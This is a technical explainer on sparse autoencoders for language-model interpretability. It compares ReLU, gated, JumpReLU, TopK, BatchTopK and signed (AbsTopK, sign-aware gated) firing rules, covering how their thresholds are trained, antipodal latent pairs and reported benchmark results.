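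The matching procedure can't establish Bal's conclusion that the SAE learned one latent for each shared line. Another latent might point along feature 8 with a cosine of 0.9990 and fire for it reliably, and the procedure would still select latent 78. The reconstruction error suggests that something like this happened. Each feature is present in 5% of inputs with an average squared value of 1/3, so losing two features completely would add about 0.03 to the error if their vectors have length 1. SAEs with the same settings had an average error of about 0.011 in Bal's earlier runs, so other latents must have represented most of what latent 78 missed.

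The result is therefore stronger evidence against the score than against the SAE. The score ignores the sign of the cosine. A version that accepted only positive cosines would not have credited latent 78 with feature 8, and would have shown whether a better match existed.

The latent's direction was still useful for steering. Removing latent 78 had no effect when feature 8 was present, because the latent was already at 0. But when Bal forced its activation to a negative value, feature 8's output rose 310 times as much as the other outputs changed on average. A latent that is useless for detecting a feature can therefore still be very effective for producing it, if its activation is set to values that its encoder never produces. These results come from one training run per SAE and only five antipodal pairs, so the numbers may not carry over to other networks.

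Bal also tested 83 concepts on an SAE for GPT-2 Small, using difference-in-means directions in place of known features. One latent was the best match for eight of them, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with positive cosines for some and negative cosines for others. The absolute cosines ranged from 0.30 to 0.70, so many of these matches were poor. Even so, searching for an astronomy latent by absolute cosine could return one that fires when astronomy is absent.

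### Telling a split axis from two features

When an SAE has two latents with opposite directions, they may be the two halves of one signed quantity or two separate features that the network represents along the same line. The SAE's weights aren't enough to distinguish these cases, because the SAE is trained on activation vectors, which can be identical in both. Distinguishing them also requires evidence from the inputs and the rest of the network.

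If the two latents have exactly opposite encoder directions, their pre-activations are e·x + a₁ and −e·x + a₂, which can both be positive only if a₁ + a₂ is positive. For example, if one latent fires when e·x is above 4.0 and the other when it is below 2.0, they can never fire on the same token, whatever the network represents. The absence of co-firing then follows from the geometry and is not evidence about the features.

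A more useful test is whether the two concepts can occur in the same input. A token can't be both early and late in a text, so latents for those two positions probably belong to one axis. Cats and tax law, however, can appear in the same text. If their latents point in opposite directions along one line, each topic should weaken the other's latent on that text. If the model still handles both topics well, it must also represent at least one of them somewhere else.

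Density is also informative, mainly when it is high. Two independent features that are each present on 40% of tokens would occur together on 16% of them, and would partly cancel each time. A network with thousands of dimensions has room to avoid this by giving the features separate directions. The densest pairs found by Sun and colleagues are therefore more likely to be split axes. In many layers of Gemma 2 2B, for example, one pair reconstructed most of the direction along which activations vary most. Low density is compatible with both explanations, because a true axis from sad to happy could also be near neutral on most tokens.

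Interventions can test how the network uses the line. In the toy model with two features, both outputs are 0 at h = 0. Adding 0.5 to h raises only the first output, subtracting 0.5 raises only the second, and the other output stays at 0 in each case. If later layers instead use the line as one signed quantity, small steps in opposite directions from a neutral input should have roughly opposite effects on the same outputs.

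One antipodal pair of latents in the last layers of Gemma 2 2B seems to work like a single quantity. The pair's combined activation correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's output, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Sun and colleagues removed the variation along the line the two latents share by setting every activation vector's position on it to that of the decoder bias, and the entropy fell. Most of this effect disappeared when they held the scaling factor of RMSNorm fixed, so the line seems to influence uncertainty mainly through the length of the activation vector. This evidence doesn't depend on finding a human concept for either latent.

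Other pairs have no stable meaning on either side. The two latents of one pair from layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one article, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues removed the part of the activation vector that lay along such a pair, added a multiple of one latent's direction, and let the model continue the text. They then used a language model to classify which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs where steering worked best, 2% to 5% of cases were unclear when the examples came from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The line along which a pair lies may represent which of two topics is active, with the topics changing from text to text.

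These steering results don't show whether such a line holds one signed quantity or two features, since pushing toward either side should work in both cases. A better test would use texts on which neither latent fires and check whether pushing toward one side makes outputs associated with the other side less likely. It should exclude the direct effect on the unembedding, which is linear and always reverses with the sign of the push. Only the effects that pass through later layers can show whether the network treats the two sides separately.

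## How activation functions decide when a latent fires

A ReLU latent fires when its pre-activation is above 0, and its activation then equals the pre-activation. Its encoder bias therefore determines both which inputs it fires on and the zero point from which its magnitude is measured. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* calls this the core problem with ReLU SAEs, because a bias that suits one purpose is often wrong for the other.

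In the running example, let the latent measure positions along d from 3.0. Inputs without the concept then average 0, inputs with it average 2.0, and each group still has a standard deviation of 0.5. With a threshold of 0, the latent gets the magnitudes right but fires on half of the inputs without the concept. If the concept's prevalence is 10%, its density is about 55%. A threshold of 1.0 cuts the false firings to 2.3% of the inputs without the concept and the density to about 12%. But the latent now measures from 1.0 as well, so its average activation on inputs with the concept falls from 2.0 to 1.0. Doubling the output brings the average back to 2.0, but it also doubles the spread, from 0.5 to 1.0. A separate threshold avoids both problems:

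| Position | ReLU, threshold 0 | ReLU, threshold 1.0 | ReLU, threshold 1.0, doubled | Separate threshold of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The paper gives a noisier example of the same point, in which interference from other features has a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1 still lets the latent fire on about 16% of inputs without the feature. The example is meant to aid intuition and was not tested on real activations.

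### Gated and JumpReLU latents

A gated latent computes two numbers from the same encoder direction e:

gate = e·(x − b) + a₁

magnitude = ReLU(m × e·(x − b) + a₂)

Here b is the decoder bias, m is a positive scale factor, and a₁ and a₂ are separate biases. The latent outputs the magnitude if the gate is positive and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table uses m = 1, a₁ = −1.0 and a₂ = 0, with b at 3.0 along d.

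Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, obtained the same behaviour with a single pre-activation z and a threshold θ:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

The two designs are equivalent as long as the gate and the magnitude use the same direction. The gate is positive exactly when z = m × e·(x − b) + a₂ is above a₂ − m × a₁, which is 1.0 in the example. The encoder bias can put the zero of the magnitude scale at 3.0 while θ puts the threshold at 4.0. At the threshold, the activation jumps from 0 to θ, so a JumpReLU latent never has an activation between the two. This jump is a problem for attribution methods such as integrated gradients, which estimate a latent's effect by adding up small changes along a path.

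The two designs differ mainly in training. ReLU SAEs usually train with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the activations. Making every activation slightly too small lowers this penalty and the overall loss, and this is the main cause of shrinkage. Gated SAEs apply the L1 penalty only to the positive part of the gate value. But the gate outputs only "on" or "off", so the reconstruction error gives its bias no gradient. The loss therefore includes the error of a second reconstruction, which is built from the positive gate values with a frozen copy of the decoder. Freezing the copy prevents the shrunken gate values from influencing the decoder directions.

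*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* measures shrinkage with a ratio that is 1 if rescaling the reconstructions wouldn't improve them and below 1 if they are too small. For attention outputs at layer 13 of Gemma-7B, a ReLU SAE with an L0 of about 23 had a ratio of 0.72, and one with an L0 of about 69 had a ratio of 0.80. A gated SAE with an L0 of 28 had a ratio of 0.99. At many places in the models tested, gated SAEs needed half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs to preserve the model's predictions equally well. The ReLU SAEs in this comparison had 50% more latents in total, because they take less compute to train than gated SAEs of the same size.

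In a one-layer language model, the researchers froze a trained ReLU SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each latent's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to the gated SAE. The rest of the improvement probably came from better encoder and decoder directions.

In a related test, Gao and colleagues kept the set of active latents fixed for each input and adjusted the activations to give the best reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs the activations rose on average, as one would expect if they had shrunk, while in TopK SAEs they did not. Again, the adjustment closed only part of the gap between the two types.

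Adding a threshold after training can also improve an SAE. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak L1 penalty and then adding a threshold sometimes works better than reaching the same sparsity with a stronger penalty. Some of the advantage of gated SAEs may therefore come simply from suppressing weak activations, a possibility the gated SAE paper raises.

### How training adjusts the threshold

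JumpReLU SAEs train with the squared reconstruction error plus an L0 penalty, which is λ times the number of active latents. An activation of 10 adds the same penalty as an activation of 1, so the penalty doesn't shrink activations. But it also makes the threshold θ hard to train. Raising θ slightly usually changes nothing for a particular input, but sometimes it switches the latent off and the loss jumps. The gradient with respect to θ is therefore 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist.

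The average loss over all inputs, by contrast, changes smoothly, because a small increase in θ switches the latent off for a small share of them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive its gradient with respect to θ as

(B − λ) × p(θ)

where p(θ) is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, and B is the average increase in squared error when the latent switches off for inputs right at the threshold. If B is less than λ, these firings cost more than they are worth, and gradient descent raises θ. If B is greater than λ, it lowers θ. The threshold settles where the two are equal.

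Hardly any input has a pre-activation of exactly θ, so training uses a narrow window of width ε around θ. For each input in the window, the SAE computes that input's contribution to B, subtracts λ and divides by ε. Inputs outside the window count as 0, and the average over the whole batch is the estimated gradient. Narrowing the window makes the estimate noisier because fewer inputs fall inside it, but widening it adds bias by including inputs that aren't close to θ. A width of 0.001 worked well across models, with activation vectors scaled to a mean squared length of 1.

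The gradient of the L0 penalty updates only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder receive gradients only from the reconstruction error, so they are trained to reconstruct the input as accurately as possible from the latents that exceed their thresholds.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs with 131,000 latents each, at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. They replaced the model's activation vectors with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text. At the same L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently worsened predictions less than gated SAEs did, and by the same amount as TopK SAEs or slightly less. Human raters found all three types of latents about equally interpretable. The researchers call JumpReLU a mild improvement, which seems right. Their full results cover only one model, although preliminary experiments with the Pythia models gave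 similar results.

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did. One likely reason is that the L1 penalty used to train gated SAEs increases with the size of the activations, so it discourages latents from having large activations on many tokens, while an L0 penalty and a TopK limit don't depend on activation size. These high-frequency latents made up less than 0.06% of all latents, but they tended to be harder to interpret.

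### The rule that each penalty implies

*AbsTopK* shows that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each follow from a way of enforcing sparsity. Suppose a latent has the pre-activation u, and we choose the activation z, which cannot be negative, that minimises

½(u − z)² + penalty

With an L1 penalty of λz, the best activation is u − λ if u is above λ and 0 otherwise, the same subtraction as in Dorrell's model.

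An L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for any positive activation, whatever its size. If the latent fires, the best activation is therefore u itself, which gives a total loss of λ. An activation of 0 gives a loss of ½u². Firing gives the lower loss when ½u² > λ, or u > √(2λ).

The TopK rule keeps the k largest positive pre-activations unchanged. This is the best choice when there is no penalty but at most k latents can be active, because leaving out the largest pre-activations would add the most error.

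For λ = 0.5, the two penalties give these activations:

| Pre-activation | L1 penalty | L0 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The L1 rule has a lower threshold than the L0 rule, 0.5 compared with 1.0, but still underestimates the strong input. Raising its λ to 1.0 would make the thresholds equal, but would reduce the activation for an input of 2.0 to 1.0. The L1 rule is a ReLU with its bias lowered by λ, so coupling the threshold and zero point is optimal under an L1 penalty. The gated and JumpReLU papers omit the factor of ½ from the loss, so the L1 rule subtracts λ/2 and the L0 threshold is √λ.

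The derivation in *AbsTopK* treats each latent separately. It arrives at an SAE encoder by taking the first step of an iterative search for the best activations, starting with all of them at 0. One step gives the exact answer if the decoder directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A dictionary with more latents than dimensions can't meet this condition, so the SAE learns its own encoder weights and biases to get closer to the best activations in one step.

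The paper also uses the derivation to explain why JumpReLU and TopK SAEs outperform ReLU SAEs. It matches ordinary ReLU to an L1 penalty with λ close to 0, and JumpReLU and TopK to stronger forms of sparsity. This is not convincing, because a learned encoder bias can supply the −λ, which makes an ordinary ReLU latent equivalent to the L1 rule for any λ. A better explanation is that the rules treat magnitudes differently.

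### How interference moves the threshold

The L0 rule gives every latent the same threshold, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate one for each. One reason for thresholds to differ is interference, because a pre-activation of 1.2 may come from a weakly active feature or from several unrelated features that project onto the same direction.

In the running example, let the spread within each group come entirely from interference, which other latents reconstruct. This latent should then contribute 2.0 when the concept is present and nothing when it is absent. Consider an input at position θ, and let q be the probability that it has the concept. If the latent stays off, the expected squared error is 4q. If it fires, it outputs θ, and the expected error is q(2 − θ)² + (1 − q)θ². Firing therefore reduces the error by

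4qθ − θ²

This is the quantity B for this latent, so the best threshold is where it equals λ. Without interference, a latent for a feature of varying strength would have a threshold of √λ, which is 1.0 if λ = 1. With interference and the same λ, the threshold depends on the prevalence and the spread:

| Prevalence | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
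| 10% | 1.28 | 1.70 |

When the two groups are equally common, an input at the midpoint is equally likely to belong to either, and firing there reduces the error by 1, whatever the spread. When the concept is rarer, an input at the midpoint probably lacks it, so the threshold has to be higher. More interference raises the threshold further, because an input must lie farther out before it is likely to have the concept. At 10% prevalence, the latent misses about a third of the inputs with the concept under the larger spread, compared with about 8% under the smaller one.

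The same concept, represented in the same place, can therefore have different thresholds in SAEs trained on different data. The calculation holds the encoder direction fixed, but in practice training can also turn it away from the sources of interference, which would reduce the effect.

### When latents compete

ReLU and JumpReLU latents fire or stay silent independently of one another. Under TopK they compete for k places. Suppose k is 2 and an SAE has four latents, with these pre-activations on two tokens:

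| | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C | Latent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Token 2 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Latent A has a value of 1.2 on both tokens, but it fires only on the first, where that value is the second-highest, and not on the second, where it is the lowest. An activation of 0 under TopK may therefore mean only that other features were stronger. Conversely, latent A would still fire on token 1 if all the values there were weak, at 0.12, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.03.

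The formula g(d·(x − c)) describes the reading of a ReLU or JumpReLU latent. It doesn't cover TopK, where the reading also depends on the input's position along every other latent's direction.

TopK ranks latents by activation, so their activations also need a common scale. Multiplying a latent's encoder weights by 2 and dividing its decoder weights by 2 leaves its contribution to the reconstruction unchanged whenever it fires, but puts it in the top k more often. In a JumpReLU SAE, doubling that latent's threshold would keep it firing on the same inputs as before. A TopK SAE has no such threshold, so which latents fire can depend on how each latent's scale is divided between encoder and decoder.

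Gao and colleagues note that using exactly k latents on every token is probably not ideal, and that it would be better to constrain the average number. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) proposed a way to do this in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. During training, the SAE pools the activations of all n tokens in a batch and keeps the n × k largest. In the example, it keeps 3.0, 2.6, 2.1 and 1.9, the four largest of the eight values. Token 1 now has one active latent and token 2 has three, while latent A is off in both.

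The pooled selection treats equal pre-activations in the same batch alike, but the same sentence could still activate different latents depending on the other tokens in the batch. BatchTopK avoids this at inference by using a fixed threshold. It takes the smallest positive activation that survives in each of many training batches, which would be 1.9 in the example, and averages these values. The SAE then works like a JumpReLU SAE with this average as the threshold for every latent. The number of active latents averages close to k on data like the training data, but it can drift on other data.

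Gao and colleagues tested a similar switch on ordinary TopK SAEs, replacing the TopK rule after training with a single fixed threshold. Reconstructions were as good as with TopK if the threshold allowed no more active latents on average than in training. Lower thresholds let more latents fire, and reconstructions were then worse than with TopK at an equally large k. The gap disappeared when they trained the SAE to reconstruct inputs with two values of k at once. The weaker pre-activations seem to be reliable only if training has used them.

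### Regions that a latent can mark out

A firing rule also limits the shape of the region in activation space where a latent is active. For ReLU and JumpReLU latents, this region is a half-space, as it is for a linear probe. The two rules give different activation magnitudes but allow the same regions. Under either rule, a latent can't fire only on the middle of a scale. If cold, lukewarm and hot lie in order along one direction, a latent that reads this direction can fire on both lukewarm and hot, but not on lukewarm alone.

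A gated latent could fire only within a wedge, the overlap of two half-spaces, if its gate and magnitude had different encoder directions. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* tested this more flexible version on a one-layer model and found that it performed slightly worse than one with a shared direction.

TopK latents fire in regions of a different shape. Suppose the SAE subtracts a vector p from its input and has no encoder biases, as in the SAEs of Gao and colleagues. Moving an input ten times as far from p multiplies every pre-activation by 10, which doesn't change their order, so the same latents are active at every distance from p along a given ray. Each latent's region is therefore a cone, or several cones joined together, with its tip at p. A TopK latent can fire on an intermediate direction and stay off on either side, which a half-space doesn't allow.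 But TopK sets no minimum strength for firing, so a weak instance of a feature activates the same latents as a strong one if everything else in the input is weaker by the same factor.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) develop this geometric view in *Projecting Assumptions*. They argue that every SAE architecture contains an assumption about how concepts are arranged in activation space, and that an SAE can fail to recover concepts that violate it. Half-spaces are a poor fit for concepts that no flat boundary can separate from the rest. If some concepts vary along many dimensions and others along only one, they need different numbers of latents, which a fixed k doesn't suit. The researchers designed an SAE that compares an input's distances from learned points instead of its projections on learned directions, so a latent can respond to a limited neighbourhood, like the lukewarm part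 of the scale.

### The number of active latents

Whichever rule an SAE uses, its designer has to decide how many latents should fire. In a TopK SAE this is k, and in a JumpReLU SAE it normally follows from λ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also describe a version of the penalty that aims for a chosen L0:

λ × (number of active latents / target − 1)²

This penalty works in both directions. If too few latents fire, it pushes the thresholds down.

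In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) use JumpReLU with a target of this kind in their SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They chose JumpReLU because it had slightly outperformed gated and TopK SAEs in earlier work and had performed well in *Gemma Scope*. Each latent learns its own threshold, and the window width is 0.001, as in the original JumpReLU experiments.

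For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues trained SAEs with targets of 80 and 160 active latents per token. The reconstructions explained about the same share of variance at both targets, but the higher target generally preserved the model's predictions better. This doesn't show that 160 is closer to the true number of features per token, since an SAE with more active latents can usually reconstruct more accurately, whether or not its latents match the network's features.

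A target that is too low can even make the latents point in the wrong directions. Take two features with directions at right angles, each with the value 1 when present. A third of the inputs have only the first feature, a third have only the second, and a third have both. An SAE with two latents but k = 1 can use only one of them per input. If its latents point exactly along the two features, it reconstructs the first two groups perfectly and misses one feature in the third, so the average squared error is about 0.33. If each latent instead tilts 22.5 degrees toward the other, the error rises from 0 to 0.15 in the first two groups but falls from 1 to 0.29 in the third. This lowers the average to about 0.20, so training favours the tilted latents, which mix the two features.

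With k = 2, the correct latents reconstruct every input. The tilted ones no longer have an advantage, because they would need a negative activation to reconstruct an input with only one feature. The amount of tilt at k = 1 depends on how often the features occur together. If inputs with both features were a tenth as common as inputs with just the first, the best tilt would be about 3 degrees.

David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso studied this problem in toy models and language models in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025). They found that SAEs with too low an L0 mix correlated features because this improves reconstruction, and that SAEs with too high an L0 also mix features. They conclude that L0 has a correct value for a given network and dataset, and that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 below it. Papers usually compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, as if every L0 were equally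 valid. In the k = 1 example, the tilted latents would score better than the correct ones on such a plot.

Adjusting the thresholds after training can't fix this problem. Each tilted latent has a pre-activation of 0.92 on inputs with only its own feature and 0.38 on inputs with only the other. A threshold of 0.5 would stop it from firing on the other feature alone, but it would still add some of that feature to the reconstruction whenever it fired.

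## Dictionaries with signed activations

Most latents in SAEs can't be negative, but the method that SAEs descend from had no such rule. Classical sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied to natural images in 1996, represents an input x as a weighted sum of dictionary directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1. It chooses the weights to minimise

½‖x − (z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …)‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

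The weights can be positive or negative, and −2.0 adds the same penalty as 2.0. In 1999 Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung used a method without negative weights to learn the parts of objects such as faces. Activation functions such as ReLU and TopK impose the same restriction on SAEs.

### What the restriction gains and loses

The restriction to nonnegative activations suits things made of parts. An image of a face may or may not contain a nose, but it can't contain a negative amount of one. Many concepts in text, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, also have no opposite for a negative activation to represent. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) note in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that zero in a TopK SAE has a clear interpretation as the absence of a concept.

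Requiring activations to be non-negative also fixes which way a latent points. If a latent's activations can have either sign, replacing its decoder direction v with −v and flipping the sign of all its activations gives the same reconstructions. Training then determines the line along which the latent lies, but the choice of positive direction is arbitrary, as in principal component analysis.

The main argument against the restriction is that it wastes latents, because a single signed quantity can take up two latents with opposite directions. *AbsTopK* calls this fragmentation and attributes some of the weaknesses of SAEs in steering to it. Nelson and colleagues also object that classical results on when a sparse code is unique require dictionary directions to have low absolute cosines with each other, while v and −v have an absolute cosine of 1, the maximum.

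How many latents a signed dictionary saves depends on what the network represents. One signed latent is enough for happiness and sadness if they are two ends of one axis. But if unrelated concepts, such as cats and tax law, happen to point in opposite directions along the same line, a signed latent combines two concepts that an analyst would want to keep apart.

Allowing negative activations doesn't settle what they mean, either. Return to the example in which sad texts lie at 1.0 along d, neutral texts at 3.0 and happy texts at 5.0, and suppose that one signed latent represents this axis. To keep the latent at 0 as often as possible, the decoder bias should sit at the most common position. With d as the positive direction, the activations are then:

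| Most common texts | Decoder bias | Sad | Neutral | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.0 | −2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Sad | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Happy | 5.0 | −4.0 | −2.0 | 0 |

The sign separates a concept from its opposite only in the first row. In the last row, a neutral text gets a negative activation because it is less happy than most of the training data.

### AbsTopK

*AbsTopK*, published in October 2025, modifies TopK so that the SAE keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values, along with their signs, and sets the others to 0. The derivation of TopK gives this rule if activations are allowed to be negative. For example, if four latents have pre-activations of 3.0, 1.2, −0.4 and −2.6 and k = 2, TopK keeps 3.0 and 1.2, while AbsTopK keeps 3.0 and −2.6.

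The researchers trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Each SAE had 16 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions. By default, k was about a tenth of the number of dimensions, but they also tested smaller values. For Qwen3-4B, the default was 256 and the smallest value was 30. AbsTopK had a lower reconstruction error than the other two at most sparsity levels and generally preserved the models' predictions better. The comparison with TopK is more reliable than the one with JumpReLU, because the researchers varied the sparsity of the JumpReLU SAEs by adjusting the threshold by hand.

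They also scored the SAEs on six tasks at two layers of each model. AbsTopK had the best score in 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost seven. Its best results were on spurious correlation removal, where it scored highest at all eight layers. One version of this task trains a profession classifier on only male professors and female nurses, then removes latents to make the classifier rely less on gender. At layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, AbsTopK scored 0.35, TopK 0.26 and JumpReLU 0.28. One of AbsTopK's losses was at layer 20 of the same model, where a probe on a few selected latents scored 0.81 with AbsTopK and 0.84 with TopK.

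The steering test set one latent to a constant value in order to make a model safer. HarmBench measures how well a model resists harmful requests, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge that shows whether steering has damaged the model. Higher is better on both. Qwen3-4B had these scores:

| Steering method | HarmBench, layer 18 | MMLU, layer 18 | HarmBench, layer 20 | MMLU, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
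| None | 17.0 | 77.3 | 17.0 | 77.3 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 79.1 | 75.0 | 78.5 | 75.7 |
| TopK SAE | 78.2 | 75.2 | 77.0 | 75.0 |
| AbsTopK SAE | 81.3 | 75.9 | 79.0 | 76.4 |
| Difference in means | 80.6 | 75.8 | 80.0 | 76.4 |

AbsTopK beat the other SAEs on both measures at both layers, and also at two layers of Gemma 2 2B. Compared with difference in means, it was better on HarmBench in one of the four cases and worse in three, and better on MMLU in three and equal in one. These differences are at most 1.0 points, and the results table has no error bars, so the two methods look about equally good. That is notable because difference in means needs labelled examples. But the test only pushes the model toward safety, so it doesn't show that the latent's opposite sign is useful.

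As evidence for two-sided latents, the paper gives the example of a latent that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". The researchers found it using pairs of sentences they wrote that differ only in that word. They chose this latent for its contrast, so the example doesn't show how common such latents are. It also doesn't show that the latent's zero is a neutral point, which would require sentences with a word such as "person". Establishing that the latent represents gender would require looking at the other words that make it positive or negative.

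### A latent with a dead zone

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (May 2026) extends the gated SAE, which determines separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. Each latent reads and writes along one direction d. From the position t = d·(x − b), where b is the decoder bias, it computes a gate value αt + β and compares this with two thresholds, δ₊ and −δ₋. The activation is

ReLU(g₊t + m) if the gate value is above δ₊

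−ReLU(−g₋t + m) if it is below −δ₋

0 otherwise

Here g₊ and g₋ are scale factors, and m is an offset. The latent's dead zone is the range in which it stays at 0. Suppose the happiness axis has b at 3.0, both thresholds at 1.0, all scale factors at 1 and the offsets at 0. A text at 5.0 gets an activation of 2.0, a text at 1.0 gets −2.0, and texts between 2.0 and 4.0 get 0. The threshold is not subtracted from the magnitude of activations outside the dead zone.

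The dead zone doesn't have to be centred on the zero of the magnitude scale. With δ₊ = 1.5 and δ₋ = 0.5, the latent outputs 0 from 2.5 to 4.5 but still measures magnitude from 3.0. A text at 4.4 therefore gets 0, while a text at 2.4 gets −0.6 even though it is much closer to 3.0. The paper proves that separate thresholds don't let the latent represent anything more, because the gate's bias β can shift the dead zone. Here, two thresholds of 1.0 and a β of −0.5 give the same result.

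The loss has the same three terms as in a gated SAE, adapted to positive and negative activations. The penalty on the gate grows with the gate value's distance from the dead zone. The auxiliary loss is the error of the second reconstruction, which uses these distances, with their signs, as activations. Without the auxiliary loss, about two latents fired per token whatever the strength of the penalty, and 98% of latents were dead.

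### Half the width

The possible saving is easy to calculate. Suppose a network has N features and a share p of them come in exactly opposite pairs. An ordinary SAE needs one latent per feature, so its width is H = N. A signed SAE needs one latent for each of the pN/2 pairs and one for each of the (1 − p)N other features:

(1 − p)N + pN/2 = H(1 − p/2)

The width falls by half if all features come in pairs, and by 5% if a tenth of them do. Each signed latent has three extra parameters, which is few compared with the thousands of entries in its decoder direction. With 2,048 dimensions, the SAE has fewer parameters overall if p, the fraction of features that come in pairs, exceeds about 0.29%.

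Two features that are not exactly opposite can lose much of their squared length when they are combined into one signed direction. If they never occur together, are equally common and strong, and have a cosine of c ≤ 0, the best shared direction loses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. This loss is zero at c = −1, 10% at c = −0.8 and 50% at c = 0.

In synthetic data with 128 signed axes, a sign-aware SAE with 128 latents had almost the same reconstruction error (0.009963) as a gated SAE with 256 latents (0.009956). A gated SAE with 128 latents had an error of 0.012981. But interference can prevent one latent from replacing two. In a two-dimensional toy model with 16 opposite pairs, fewer than 5% of pairs were correctly represented by a single latent once two or more pairs were active at the same time.

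The researchers took real activations from three sites in the middle of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B: the output of the MLP (the block of neurons), the output of attention, and the residual stream (the running sum that layers add to). They compared a sign-aware SAE with 16,384 latents to gated SAEs with 32,768 and 16,384 latents, all with an L0 of 64. The table gives the differences in R², the share of variance explained, and a plus sign means the sign-aware SAE did better. The last column shows how many of its latents fired often enough on both sides for the researchers to estimate a magnitude scale for each.

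| Site | R², gated SAE twice as wide | R², gated SAE of equal width | Latents used on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP | +0.016 | +0.017 | 28% |
| Pythia-1B, attention | −0.008 | −0.008 | 14% |
| Pythia-1B, residual stream | +0.0005 | +0.0001 | 48% |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP | +0.022 | +0.013 | 77% |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention | −0.007 | −0.006 | 32% |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual stream | −0.001 | −0.002 | 8% |

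The sign-aware SAE thus did about as well as a gated SAE twice its size, or slightly better. But the two columns of R² differences are nearly the same, so doubling the gated SAE's width hardly helped, and at the SmolLM3-3B MLP it made reconstruction worse. The reason is probably dead latents. At the Pythia-1B MLP, 74% of the wide gated SAE's latents were dead, which left about 8,600 working ones, roughly as many as in the narrower gated SAE. Nearly all 16,384 of the sign-aware SAE's latents worked, so it had almost twice as many working latents as the wide gated SAE. Avoiding dead latents is an advantage, but it isn't evidence that one signed latent can replace two ordinary ones.

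The sign-aware SAE failed more seriously at full width. On the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B, its R² fell as low as −4.3, far worse than always outputting the mean. The thresholds stay fixed for the first 80,000 training steps, and the collapse typically began within ten steps of their becoming trainable. All 12 follow-up runs, which varied the length of this fixed period and the weight of the auxiliary loss, also collapsed. No run collapsed when the researchers reset a dead latent's threshold each time they reinitialised the latent. The half-width SAE in the table used these resets at this site and the full-width SAE did not, so the half-width SAE's stability can't be attributed to its smaller size.

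Including the full-width SAEs, the share of latents used on both sides ranged from 3.9% to 76.7%, always above the 0.29% at which signed latents begin to save parameters. The paper acknowledges that this share is not an estimate of p, since a latent may combine unrelated features. At the Pythia-1B MLP, almost 100% of AbsTopK latents were used on both sides, compared with 28% for the sign-aware SAE trained on the same activations. The share must therefore depend heavily on the firing rule, so it is weak evidence of how many signed features the network has.

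### Two sides, rarely two opposites

An appendix to the paper directly tests whether the two sides of a latent are opposites. The researchers sampled 150 latents used on both sides, 25 from the half-width SAE at each of the six sites. For each side, they took eight passages with the strongest activations and four chosen at random from those on which the latent fired, and marked the token where it fired. Two language models judged the passages independently, without knowing which side was positive or how strong the activations were. Each model described both sides, then classified the pair as a coherent opposition, a shared domain without opposition, unrelated, or unclear.

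The judges agreed on a classification for 135 latents, and only two of these, or 1.5%, were coherent oppositions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 4.7%. The researchers ran the same test on several controls:

| Source of the two sides | Judged unrelated |
|---|---|
| Sign-aware latents | 64% |
| AbsTopK latents | 59% |
| Nearly opposite pairs of gated latents | 63% |
| Random pairings across latents | 65% |

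By this measure, the two sides of a signed latent are no more closely related than two sides taken from different latents. One of the rare exceptions, a latent in the residual stream of Pythia-1B, has concrete, countable nouns on one side and abstract plural nouns on the other.

Both judges correctly labelled all four test items with an obvious opposition, so they could recognise clear opposites. They were less reliable when the researchers split passages from one side of a latent into two sets. The judges found these sets related in only 75% of cases. Another limitation is that both judges found both sides at least partly interpretable in only 36% of the signed latents. Even among these, two oppositions amount to just 4%. This is good evidence that nameable opposites are rare in SAEs of this kind, at least for models with one to three billion parameters.

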